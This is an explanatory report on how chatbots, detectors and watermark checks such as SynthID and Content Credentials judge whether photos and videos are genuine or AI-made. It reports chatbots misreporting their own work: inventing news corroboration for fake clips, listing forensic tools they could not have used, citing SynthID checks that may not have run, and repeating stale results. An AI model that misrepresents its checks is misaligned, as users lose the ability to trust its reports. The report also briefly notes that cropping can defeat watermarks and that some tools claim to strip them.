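Tools helped Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached 81.57% balanced accuracy, the highest of the models with tools. They made the smaller of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, far more suspicious. It accepted 79% of the supported images without them but only 51% with them. The model may have treated a failure to find support as a refutation, the mistake GPT-5 made about Gaza, though the scores alone can't confirm this. After training on several thousand reviewed investigations and on corrected decisions of its own, the same model with tools accepted 80% of the supported images and rejected 78% of the refuted ones. It still needed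 to match pictures as well as words, since its share of correct and well-grounded answers fell from 52% to 40% without image retrieval.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about seven in ten supported images, with or without tools. Many supported images are AI-made, and a model that treats "AI-made" as "false" would reject them. Its low score may therefore be partly due to misinterpreting the question.

Better evidence may help chatbots more than a better model would. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that leading models did poorly at checking written claims, even with web search and advanced reasoning. They did better when given high-quality evidence that people had selected.

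### The liar's dividend

A wrong "fake" verdict most helps people embarrassed by the genuine picture. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The tactic relies on people knowing that convincing fakes exist, and even professionals now doubt what they see. According to Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust*, journalists hesitated over a photo of Maduro in handcuffs that Donald Trump had posted, and The New York Times found AI detection tools of little help.

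Experiments have had somewhat mixed results on whether the tactic works against video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe an earlier series of experiments in which American politicians gained support by calling written reports of a scandal fake, but the results for video were inconclusive. They suspected that some participants already knew the videos, which would have made a denial harder to believe.

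Their own experiment, run in early 2024, used two genuine videos that few people in Germany would have seen, each showing a different American state politician slurring their words. Each of the 182 participants, most of them students, watched one of the videos along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and others read an apology, both written by the researchers.

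The false denial worked better than the apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 after the denial and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The denial also made participants more likely to think the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 means undecided, their average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one video and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. The denial left participants roughly undecided about the second video, but that may be enough to serve a politician's purpose.

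In the researchers' statistical breakdown, belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 points of the total advantage of 1.22, or about a sixth. Some of the rest may arise because the comparison was with an apology, which concedes the misconduct. No group saw a politician who stayed silent. The participants also had no vote and probably no party loyalty at stake. Loyalty may well strengthen the effect. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

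None of these experiments included a chatbot's verdict, so its effect has to be inferred. Listeners can discount a politician's cry of "deepfake" because the motive is obvious, but the same claim from a chatbot, which has no stake in the scandal, looks like independent confirmation. The chatbot's answer may also include an account of searches that found nothing, or a list of forensic tools like Copilot's, which a plain denial lacks. The politician doesn't even have to make the claim, since any supporter can ask a chatbot about the image. If the chatbot calls the downloaded file real, the Tow Center's results suggest that a screenshot of it might get a different verdict.

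Assistants can also make a false denial harder to sustain by correctly calling a photograph real and linking to the original and its credit. The two Claude models in EVID-Bench correctly judged 95% of the authentic videos to be real. But this protection is weakest for people without a news agency behind them. Reuters can answer a false verdict by pointing to its archive, while a bystander who has just posted a phone video has no published copy to point to. A chatbot that treats the lack of one as a sign of fakery is especially likely to misjudge that video.

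## Tests on AI-made video: assistants that answer "real" almost every time

The main fault testers have found with AI-made video is that some of the best-known assistants accept nearly every clip as real, the opposite of the error of calling a Reuters photograph fake. NewsGuard found this in a small test of the public chatbots in January 2026, and a much larger academic test that summer helps to explain it.

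### Twenty Sora videos

NewsGuard keeps a database of false claims that have spread online. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *AI Fools Itself* that NewsGuard's analysts took 20 of these claims and made a video of each with OpenAI's Sora. One video appears to show an American immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. In another, a Delta Air Lines employee kicks a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat.

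Sora adds a small logo that bounces around the frame. The analysts left the logo on one copy of each video and erased it from another with a free online tool. They uploaded both copies to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about the videos with the logo and 40 about the videos without it. The table shows how many answers did not identify the video as AI-made.

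| Chatbot | Failures, logo erased | Failures, logo visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

When the logo was visible, the chatbots usually cited it, along with other signs of AI generation such as distortions and unnatural lighting. Most of those distortions were presumably still there after the logo was removed, yet the chatbots then judged the same videos to be real. As in the cropping test by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the chatbots had probably based their answer on the logo and added the other signs afterwards as support. Grok did not always identify the logo correctly. It described a video about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

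Some of the wrong answers came with false corroboration. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources confirmed the arrest of the six-year-old or were consistent with it.

NewsGuard's failure rates include refusals to answer, which it counted as failures because they left the user uninformed. That is defensible, but "I can't tell" does much less harm than "this is real", and the published totals don't separate the two. The sample is also small, and Grok's result differs from ChatGPT's by a single answer. NewsGuard named the products but not the model versions.

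OpenAI did not dispute the result. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". Felix didn't address why ChatGPT so seldom tells users this. In a more typical reply, about a video of new UK phones, ChatGPT said that the clip did not appear to be AI-generated.

Every video in the test was fake, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. Without genuine footage for comparison, the test also can't show whether ChatGPT was examining the clips and misjudging them or giving almost any clip the same answer.

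### Fakes that start from a genuine frame

Liang and colleagues published RA-Bench in August 2026. It contains 1,830 genuine clips of wars, natural disasters, accidents, political events and other scenes where a fake could cause public harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each clip and turned the description into a prompt. Nine video generators then received the prompt and the clip's first frame, and each produced its own version of what happened next. One genuine clip begins with a rocket on its launch pad, and the fakes start from the same frame and show an invented lift-off.

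This imitates how a forger could easily animate a real news picture. It produced 16,056 fakes, slightly fewer than requested, because the safety filters of some commercial generators rejected some of the requests. The researchers removed the sound and compressed all the clips in the same way so that the file format would not reveal which ones were fake.

In June and July 2026, the researchers showed the clips to ten general-purpose models. Each model received 16 still frames in order, shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side, which left about an eighth of the pixels in a typical frame from these generators. The models got no sound, caption, file name or other metadata, and were told to judge only what they could see.

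GPT-5.5's scores, given earlier, resolve the question that NewsGuard's test left open. GPT-5.5 missed more than 95% of the fakes but almost never called a genuine clip fake. A model that misjudged clips in a more ordinary way would make both kinds of mistake.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, caught between 52% and 54% of the fakes and accepted between 72% and 75% of the genuine clips. Its balanced accuracy of about 63% was the best of the ten, but it still called at least a quarter of the genuine crisis footage fake. For a bystander who has filmed an air strike, Gemini would be more dangerous than an assistant that almost always answers "real". Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus fell in between, catching about a fifth of the fakes and accepting about nine in ten genuine clips.

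Gemini's balanced accuracy also varied widely between generators. It was 74.5% on clips from LTX, an open-source generator, but only 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one. Forgers choose their own tools, so the lower figure is a better guide to how Gemini would perform on videos made to deceive.

The Gemini and ChatGPT apps may do better than these models did, because they may receive a sharper picture and can search the web. But NewsGuard tested the apps, and they did badly too. Search experiments by Yu, Yang and colleagues showed that searching helps less with AI-made footage than with recycled footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of their nine models at explaining face swaps, identified only 31% of the false points in the face-swap videos, which the researchers had chosen to be hard.

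Neither NewsGuard nor Liang and colleagues tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, and there seems to be no published test of those models' verdicts on video. The evidence that assistants default to "real" covers GPT-5.5 and the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that were public in January 2026. Newer models could well do better, since models have improved quickly on still pictures. But video generators have also been improving, so the clips may be harder to judge.

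### How much a verdict of "real" is worth

Suppose someone collects 2,000 clips, half of them fake, and asks for a verdict on each. The table applies the error rates that the two models had when Liang and colleagues asked for a one-word answer.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called real | 956 of 1,000 | 456 of 1,000 |
| Genuine clips called real | 992 of 1,000 | 724 of 1,000 |
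| Chance that a clip called "real" is fake | 49% | 39% |
| Fakes called fake | 44 of 1,000 | 544 of 1,000 |
| Genuine clips called fake | 8 of 1,000 | 276 of 1,000 |
| Chance that a clip called "fake" is fake | 85% | 66% |

The 49% comes from dividing the fakes that GPT-5.5 called real by all the clips it called real:

956 / (956 + 992) = 0.49

If half of the clips are fake, a "real" verdict from GPT-5.5 lowers the chance that a given clip is fake from 50% to 49%. If only one in ten is fake, the verdict lowers the chance from 10% to 9.7%. The user has learned almost nothing, but will probably feel that the clip has been checked.

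GPT-5.5's "fake" verdicts are much more informative, but the model called only 52 of the 2,000 clips fake. Gemini's "real" verdicts are somewhat informative, but not enough to justify sharing a clip that might well be fake.

GPT-5.5 picked up more from the frames than its verdicts show. In another version of the test, the researchers asked for both a verdict and a score from 0 to 100 for how AI-generated each clip looked. They measured how well the scores ranked the clips using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 still called almost every clip real, but its scores reached an AUC of 62.1%, nearly level with Gemini's 63.6%.

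The two results are compatible because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while a verdict depends on the model's threshold for saying "fake". Suppose a model gives most genuine clips a score of 3 and most fakes a score of 6, but says "fake" only above 50. It ranks the clips roughly correctly but calls them all real. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5, which gave low scores to both kinds of clip. Liang and colleagues did not investigate why its threshold is so high. The reason may be that training discourages accusations, or that most of the video a model learns from is genuine.

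Moving the cut-off would help only a little. With an AUC of 62%, even a well-chosen cut-off would probably leave balanced accuracy at around 60%, and it would flag many more genuine clips as fake. Users also can't learn much from a single score, because each model uses the scale differently. One small Qwen model gave genuine clips an average score of 77.5 and fakes 81.7, while a larger one gave them 1.1 and 1.6. Most people would find a score of 77 from the smaller model alarming, even though that is about its average for genuine clips.

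### Changing the question

Besides asking for a one-word verdict and a score, Liang and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asked the model to rate five aspects of the clip, including texture, lighting and motion, before giving a verdict. The frames and the task of telling real from fake were the same for every prompt. The table shows the share of fakes that each of four models caught with each prompt.

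| Model | One-word verdict | Five aspects, then verdict | Score, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19.7% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.2% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 51.8% | 52.3% |

With the longer prompt, the smallest Qwen model switched from calling most clips real to calling almost all of them fake, and the other small Qwen model did the reverse. Neither became much better or worse at telling real clips from fake ones. The smallest model caught 97.8% of the fakes but accepted only 1.8% of the genuine clips as real. A test on fakes alone, like NewsGuard's test of the chatbots, would have suggested that the longer prompt had turned a poor detector into an excellent one.

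The leading models' answers hardly changed. That is reassuring about Gemini but is little evidence in favour of GPT-5.5, since a model that always gives the same answer is bound to be consistent. NewsGuard included "is this AI-generated" partly to see whether a more explicit question would help, but it published only the combined totals, so its test doesn't establish whether it does for the apps.

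Asking for separate ratings of five aspects of a clip did not produce a closer inspection either. Gemini gave the same number for all five in 55% of its complete answers. GPT-5.5 usually gave five different numbers, but its ratings for motion and for changes over time were slightly worse than chance at separating fakes from genuine clips (AUCs of 48.6% and 44.9%, where chance is 50%). A GPT-5.5 answer that the movement in a clip looks natural is therefore not evidence that the clip is real.

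### People are fooled by the same clips

To be useful, an assistant has to improve on what people can see for themselves. Liang and colleagues had 20 students judge the same collection. Three students watched each clip and chose "real", "uncertain" or "generated". The students recognised 60.3% of the fakes and 71.9% of the genuine clips. If "uncertain" counts as a mistake, their balanced accuracy was about 66%, a little above Gemini's 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because it had 16 small frames while the students could replay the full moving clip.

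The least suspicious student caught 18.8% of the fakes, and the most suspicious caught 87.5%. All 20 found clips from commercial generators harder to recognise as fake than clips from open-source ones. Seedance 2.0 was the hardest for them, as it was for Gemini, and they recognised only 40.7% of its clips.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different kind of footage. They used clips from seven recent generators showing one person speaking, as in an official statement or studio interview. People caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the genuine clips.

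An assistant's performance on fakes that have already fooled people matters most to someone seeking a second opinion. Liang and colleagues took the fakes that all three students had called real and showed them to two more reviewers, who both called 633 of them real too. With the one-word prompt, Gemini identified 34.3% of those 633 as fake, compared with 49.9% of the fakes in a general sample with the same mix of generators. It called 75.2% of the matching genuine clips real. If half the clips are fake, footage like this that Gemini calls real still has about a 47% chance of being fake.

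So the assistant and the viewer tend to miss the same fakes. When a person finds a clip convincing and asks Gemini about it, Gemini is probably less accurate on that clip than its average suggests. It still caught a third of the fakes that five people had judged real, so a check that takes a few seconds has some value.

### Faces in still pictures

The same families of models do considerably better on still images. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) gave six models 50 genuine photographs of faces and 350 AI-made ones from seven leading image generators. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy, at 78.8%. Gemini 3 scored 69.5%, GPT-5 64.5% and the older GPT-4o 58.3%. These averages don't separate missed fakes from false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether any model tended to answer "real". GPT-5.6-sol's higher score in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues suggests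 the improvement has continued.

Portraits are easier to judge than war zones because the face fills the frame at high resolution, the composition is predictable, and the model sees the whole item, whereas RA-Bench showed it only a small sample. Results still depended heavily on the generator. The six models averaged 80.6% on images from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4% on those from Gemini 3, about the same as guessing.

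Salamon and colleagues also showed the models pairs of pictures, one genuine and one AI-made, and asked which was the fake. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose slightly to 82.5%. Gemini 2.5's fell to 45.5%, and was only 21.3% when the fake came from Gemini 3. Guessing would score about 50%, so in those pairs Gemini 2.5 could evidently tell the pictures apart but usually took the real photograph for the fake. One possible reason is that pictures from the newest generators fit a model's learned pattern for photographs better than ordinary snapshots do.

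The study found no clear advantage for models judging images from their own company. GPT-5.2 was better at recognising images from Flux.2 Pro than from either OpenAI generator, which makes ChatGPT's failure on Sora videos less surprising. A company that makes both the generator and the assistant can have the assistant look for a hidden watermark, but without one, common ownership doesn't seem to help the assistant notice anything that others miss.

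### Would a purpose-built detector do better?

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a 2026 test of more than a dozen AI-detection tools and chatbots in over 1,000 scans. Many of the detectors quickly recognised a simple AI-made picture of two people laughing. ChatGPT did not, although it had made the picture moments earlier. The detectors had more trouble with an invented scene of a seaport, and most of them missed AI edits to real photographs. Only a few could analyse video, with mixed results, though they did well on genuine recordings. The article gives no overall error rates, so it doesn't show whether the detectors did better than the assistants overall.

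That lead depends on whether a detector was trained on similar fakes. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the highest score among twelve detector versions was 99.8% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early open generator, but 76.4% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

Video detectors have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues used RA-Bench to test seven conventional detectors, which look for statistical traces of AI generation and give each clip a score. These detectors had reached AUCs of 68% to 99% on earlier public collections, but on RA-Bench their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of genuine clips, the detectors caught fewer than one fake in twelve.

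Another approach is to train a general model further on labelled real and fake videos. Two versions of one such system, Skyra, reached balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 69.5% on RA-Bench, better than Gemini. But Liang and colleagues found that Skyra's first version caught 33.8% of the fakes from one generator when the clips varied in length and 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds.

Skyra receives each frame labelled with its time in the video. When the researchers replaced these times with plain frame numbers without changing the pictures, balanced accuracy fell to about 55% for both versions. In Skyra's training data, 53% of the fakes ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, against 4% of the genuine videos. The system had apparently learned that a five-second clip is probably fake. That rule fits the training data, but it doesn't help detect a fake that someone has trimmed by half a second.

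Clips also change as people share them. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues took 150 genuine clips and their 1,350 fake counterparts, compressed them again, halved their resolution, cut them to eight frames a second and added an invented news badge in the corner. They tested five set-ups of specially trained models: both versions of Skyra, each run once with times and once with frame numbers, and BusterX++. Average fake recall fell from 46.0% on the original clips to 1.4% on the altered ones. After these changes, the specially trained models were even more inclined than GPT-5.5 to answer "real".

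Lower resolution did the most damage, which makes sense if the traces of generation lie in fine detail. The badge's effect is more troubling, because it hides almost nothing. When the researchers added it to clips they had otherwise only recompressed, the share of fakes the models caught fell from 29.9% to 14.0%, and the share of genuine clips they accepted rose from 79.1% to 88.5%. The models treated a logo in the corner as a sign of authenticity, much as some viewers would. Liang and colleagues did not run this experiment on GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Those two had already received shrunken frames in the main test, so they had less detail to lose, but a badge might affect them too.

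The strongest evidence for purpose-built systems comes from *WeVisForensics* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system developed at Tencent and Nanjing University. A main model looks over the whole video and selects what to examine more closely. It can then run up to four inspections of particular moments, using models each trained to check one thing, such as whether objects move plausibly or whether lettering holds its shape. The lettering check enlarges the text first, and audio tools examine any speech. These steps address shortcomings of showing a model 16 small, silent frames. The system averaged 95.2% accuracy across four benchmarks, nine points above the best earlier detector.

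The 95.2% is not yet a reason to trust the system with a new clip from the news, because the detectors that failed on RA-Bench had also done well on earlier benchmarks. Du and colleagues built one of the four benchmarks themselves. Their main model also receives the time of each frame and the length of the video, the kind of information that misled Skyra. The model may not be misusing this information, but rerunning the test without it would be an easy way to find out.

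General assistants have one advantage over specialist detectors because they know more about the world. For *VideoVeritas*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected over 200 videos from TikTok, YouTube and Bilibili that a viewer can judge from known facts, without looking for flaws in the picture. General models can reason correctly about such clips, while Skyra missed many of the fakes among them because it was trained to search for visual defects. Tan and colleagues therefore trained their own detector to keep the general model's reasoning on these videos and to examine the rest more closely. Knowledge of the world helps little, though, against a fake of something that could easily have happened, such as a flooded street or an explosion in a city already at war.

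## Watermark checks built into Gemini and OpenAI's tools

In October 2025, a picture spread in the Philippines that seemed to show the politician Elizaldy Co on a street in Portugal. Co was caught up in a corruption scandal over flood-control projects and had left the country. People trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, whether the picture was real, and it said it was. Eugenio and colleagues reported in November that AFP had traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator.

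VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, used a reverse image search to trace the picture to a Facebook group for AI enthusiasts, where someone had posted it with the full prompt on 3 October. Three days later other users were presenting it as news, and posts by three of them drew more than 21,000 shares. When VERA Files ran the prompt through Gemini, it got a very similar picture.

Google also had a detector for its own images, which had carried a hidden watermark called SynthID since 2023. In May 2025 it announced a checking portal, *SynthID Detector*, but only selected testers could use it, and AI Mode apparently had no connection to it. On 20 November, more than six weeks after the Co picture appeared, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced a watermark check for Gemini in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* and promised one for Search "soon". AI Mode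 received it in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. People who asked about the picture before then almost certainly got a language model's assessment of it rather than a watermark check.

The Gemini app had the same gap before the launch. In autumn 2025, both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot told users that a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir was genuine. AFP found that it was made with Gemini.

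### A pattern in the pixels and a signed record

SynthID adds its watermark after the generator has made an image, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image*. A second model, the encoder, changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. When someone later uploads a copy, a third model, the decoder, looks for the pattern without needing the original for comparison.

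The pattern can also carry a short message, which may be how a checker distinguishes one company's mark from another's. A stronger pattern survives more compression and cropping but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged copy. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can add it to any generator, including another company's.

Content Credentials are a record attached to the file. Software that makes or edits a picture adds an entry describing what it did, signed with a cryptographic key belonging to the software's maker. A checker can confirm who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file without adding a new signed entry. The record can include the model and the time of creation, far more than a watermark usually provides. It is also much easier to lose than a watermark, since many platforms remove it on upload.

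Cameras and news organisations can sign Content Credentials too, so a record can support the claim that a picture came from a camera. SynthID can't do that, because a genuine photograph has no SynthID mark. But even a camera's signature only shows how the file was made, not whether the scene was staged or the caption is true.

### What the two tools report

A Gemini user uploads a file and asks about it in ordinary words. Google's help page for the feature, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, suggests questions such as "Was this image/video/audio created or edited by Google AI?" and "Is this a real video?" A watermark check can answer only the first, and only if the mark has survived.

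Kohli and Richardson wrote that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to reply. Its answer therefore mixes a detector's result with a language model's impression, without marking which is which. The two differ greatly in quality, as Gemini's conflicting answers about CNET's cat picture showed.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May 2026, alongside the Content Credentials it already used, and opened a public checking page called Verify. A user uploads a file directly to the page, without going through a chatbot, and the page reports whether it found Content Credentials, a SynthID mark or neither. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the tool draws no definite conclusion when it finds neither signal.

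The version for software developers gives more detail. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, it reports the two signals separately and gives no overall verdict. The signals can differ for the same image, as in the documentation's sample result, where Content Credentials are "detected" and SynthID is "not_detected". If the credentials come from another company, the outcome is "not_detected", even if they record that an AI made the picture. The name of the company that signed them may still appear in another field, which a journalist who reads only the outcome could miss.

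### Found and not found

How much you can learn from a missing watermark depends mostly on what share of fakes carry one that the tool can read. Nobody knows that share for the pictures people ask about.

Suppose half of 1,000 pictures are AI-made. The tool finds 90% of the marks it can read and wrongly reports a mark in one in every 1,000 genuine pictures. The table gives the chance that a picture is AI-made after each result.

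| AI-made pictures with a readable mark | If the tool finds a mark | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 48% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 16% |

In the first row, 50 of the 500 AI-made pictures carry a mark and the tool finds 45. That leaves 455 AI-made pictures among those without a detected mark, along with nearly all of the 500 genuine ones:

455 / (455 + 499.5) = 0.48

The doubt about the picture has gone from 50% to 48%. A positive result is almost equally convincing in all three rows, while a negative one becomes useful only if marking is nearly universal. (The 90% is invented for the example. The one in 1,000 is the setting at which Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems, and the public tools may do better or worse.)

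A "no watermark found" result is fairly weak evidence that Google's AI did not make the picture. Users can easily take it to mean that no AI made the picture, that it is real, or even that its caption is right, but the check tests none of these. Google's help page also overstates the result. It says that if Gemini doesn't detect a SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though it concedes that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations and that a small edit may never carry one. OpenAI gives developers better advice, telling them to treat "not_detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a human made the content.

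It is unclear how often people take these steps, because the published tests cover the tools and not their users. But telling someone who asks "is this a real video?" that the check came back negative strongly encourages them to take them.

People can also infer too much from a positive result. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that if Verify found a signal, OpenAI's tools had generated the image. By August, it had changed this to "generated by, or exported from" its tools, and in November the page for OpenAI's checker used the wording "processed by OpenAI tools". The later wordings could also describe a genuine photograph that somebody uploaded to ChatGPT to brighten or crop. Full Fact noted that Google has acknowledged the same ambiguity in its own mark. A fact-checker who finds a mark in a news photograph still has to find the original and compare the two.

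### Who reads whose marks

Google and OpenAI both now use SynthID, but their tools can't necessarily read each other's marks. According to its help page, Gemini can "currently only recognize content created by Google AI tools", and Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, was still quoting that warning on 6 October 2026. So a ChatGPT picture may carry a SynthID watermark and still get a negative SynthID result from Gemini. Gemini can also read other companies' Content Credentials, which would identify some of these pictures, but only if the metadata has survived.

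Google solved part of the problem the next day. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a separate detector, open to everyone, for content from Google's AI or from "tools from our industry partners". Romero (2026) reported, in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, that support for Apple's models would follow "soon". Other companies have built detectors for their own marks. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, surveyed these detectors after the summer.

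| Tool | Whose hidden watermarks it reads | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's | Images, audio, video under 90 seconds |
| Google's separate detector | Google's and its partners' | Images, audio, video |
| OpenAI Verify | OpenAI's | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's scanner | Meta's | Images, audio, video |
| TikTok's preview tool | Those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance | Images, video |

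Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious picture came from may therefore need four of these tools, and four negative results still wouldn't rule out generators that none of them covers. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners. The list may be incomplete, but it doesn't include xAI, whose Grok makes images. Many smaller companies have little reason to join, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) pointed out. Generators that people download are the hardest gap to close. A company can watermark every picture made on its own website, but someone who runs a model on a private computer can skip that step.

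The number of marked items has grown quickly. Google reported more than 10 billion in May 2025 and 20 billion that November. The total was over 100 billion images and videos in May 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*) and 180 billion by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). These totals don't measure what share of deceptive pictures carry a mark. People planning a deception have a reason to avoid Google's generator, unlike people who make pictures for fun.

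Many fakes still carry these watermarks, though, and fact-checkers have used them to expose fake images. After Spain won the World Cup in July 2026, several pictures showed the footballer Lamine Yamal celebrating with a Palestinian flag. Full Fact's *AI images of Spain’s Lamine Yamal celebrating World Cup win* (2026) reports that some of them carried OpenAI's mark and another carried Google's, so a single company's tool would have missed part of the set. In the same month, the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID to expose a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the mark had survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms. In January, SynthID had also exposed a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro between two American drug enforcement agents. The most widely shared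 copy looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes detection harder, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a clearer copy gave a positive result. It therefore helps to look for the clearest available copy before accepting a negative result.

Verify doesn't accept video, so checking a clip from OpenAI's tools requires a workaround. In October 2026 Lead Stories checked a clip of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. It uploaded a single still to Verify, which found a SynthID mark. Hive, a general AI detector, also scored the clip as 92.7% likely to be AI-made. Lead Stories concluded that somebody had made the video with OpenAI's tools, which may well be right. But OpenAI's help page lists SynthID for images and audio only, so someone may instead have made a picture with ChatGPT and animated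 it with another company's generator. The clip is fake either way, but the SynthID result doesn't establish which company's tool made the video.

### The same picture, three answers

The best-known contradiction concerns a picture that the White House posted on X on 22 January 2026. It showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist, weeping as officers arrested her. According to Fortune (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong was composed. Her attorney, who was there, told The Intercept (2026) that she had not been crying. When reporters asked about the picture, a White House spokesperson said that "the memes will continue". Nobody seriously disputed that the picture was altered, but it was unclear whose software had altered it.

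The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) recounts three attempts to find out:

- In the first, the reporters gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published this.
- A few hours later Google said it couldn't reproduce the result, and the reporters asked again. Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although they had named it in the question. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version and not the one they had asked about.
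- Less than an hour after that, Gemini did cite SynthID, and said that Google's AI had not made the image.

Google never explained the discrepancy. The detector may have given different results on the same file, or it may not have run every time. In the first attempt Gemini had the altered picture and the original side by side, so it could have identified the doctored one by comparing them and then credited SynthID, much as Copilot listed forensic tools it could not have used. That would explain why no one at Google could repeat the finding, but only the company's logs could confirm it. The second answer is the most worrying of the three, because a user who had asked only once, at that moment, would have been told that the picture was genuine, even though its own publisher treated it as a joke.

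A simpler fault came to light in July, when Gemini was found to repeat its answer about one file when asked about the next. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes a test that Lead Stories ran after getting conflicting results on one video. Its staff used an AI-made picture of a robot, a real photograph of a fact-checker and a short video of each. In each of four chats, they uploaded one item and asked about a SynthID watermark, then did the same with an item of the opposite kind. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, so it reported a watermark in real items that followed AI-made ones and missed the watermark in AI-made items that followed real ones. Each time, the screen showed a message that Gemini was connecting to the verification tool, so the user had good reason to think it had run a new check.

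Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault everywhere, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Schenk suspects that connecting the detector to a chatbot caused the fault. That seems likely, because OpenAI's separate page has no conversation where results could get mixed up. Any Gemini result from before the fix is worth rechecking if the user had put several files into one chat. The fault doesn't easily explain the White House case, because Gemini gave different answers about different files in its first reply.

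Google's separate detector has had problems too. Two weeks after the tool opened to the public, Full Fact reported that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Their denials don't prove that all five results were wrong, since a politician may not know that an aide used an AI feature to tidy up a picture. But Google then updated the tool, which suggests it thought something needed correcting. Such labels matter to politicians accused of posting fakes and to those hoping to dismiss a rival's genuine picture.

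There is little published data on error rates to show how unusual such cases are. Gowal and colleagues measured errors for SynthID-O, a variant that Google supplies to partners. They set each system they compared to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, then measured how many marked images it missed after various alterations. This controlled test covered only the watermark model, whereas the faults in Gemini seem to have come from the chatbot, which may skip the check or report the wrong file's result. Neither company's help pages give an error rate for its public tool. OpenAI wrote on its June page only that errors "can happen, but they are rare", and the August version no longer has that sentence.

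### Removing a mark and forging one

Some watermarks are lost by accident. EBU Spotlight recounts that Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's scanner missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Some people also try to remove watermarks on purpose, and EBU Spotlight mentions tools whose makers claim they can strip SynthID. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say they concentrated on making the main attacks on SynthID difficult and expensive.

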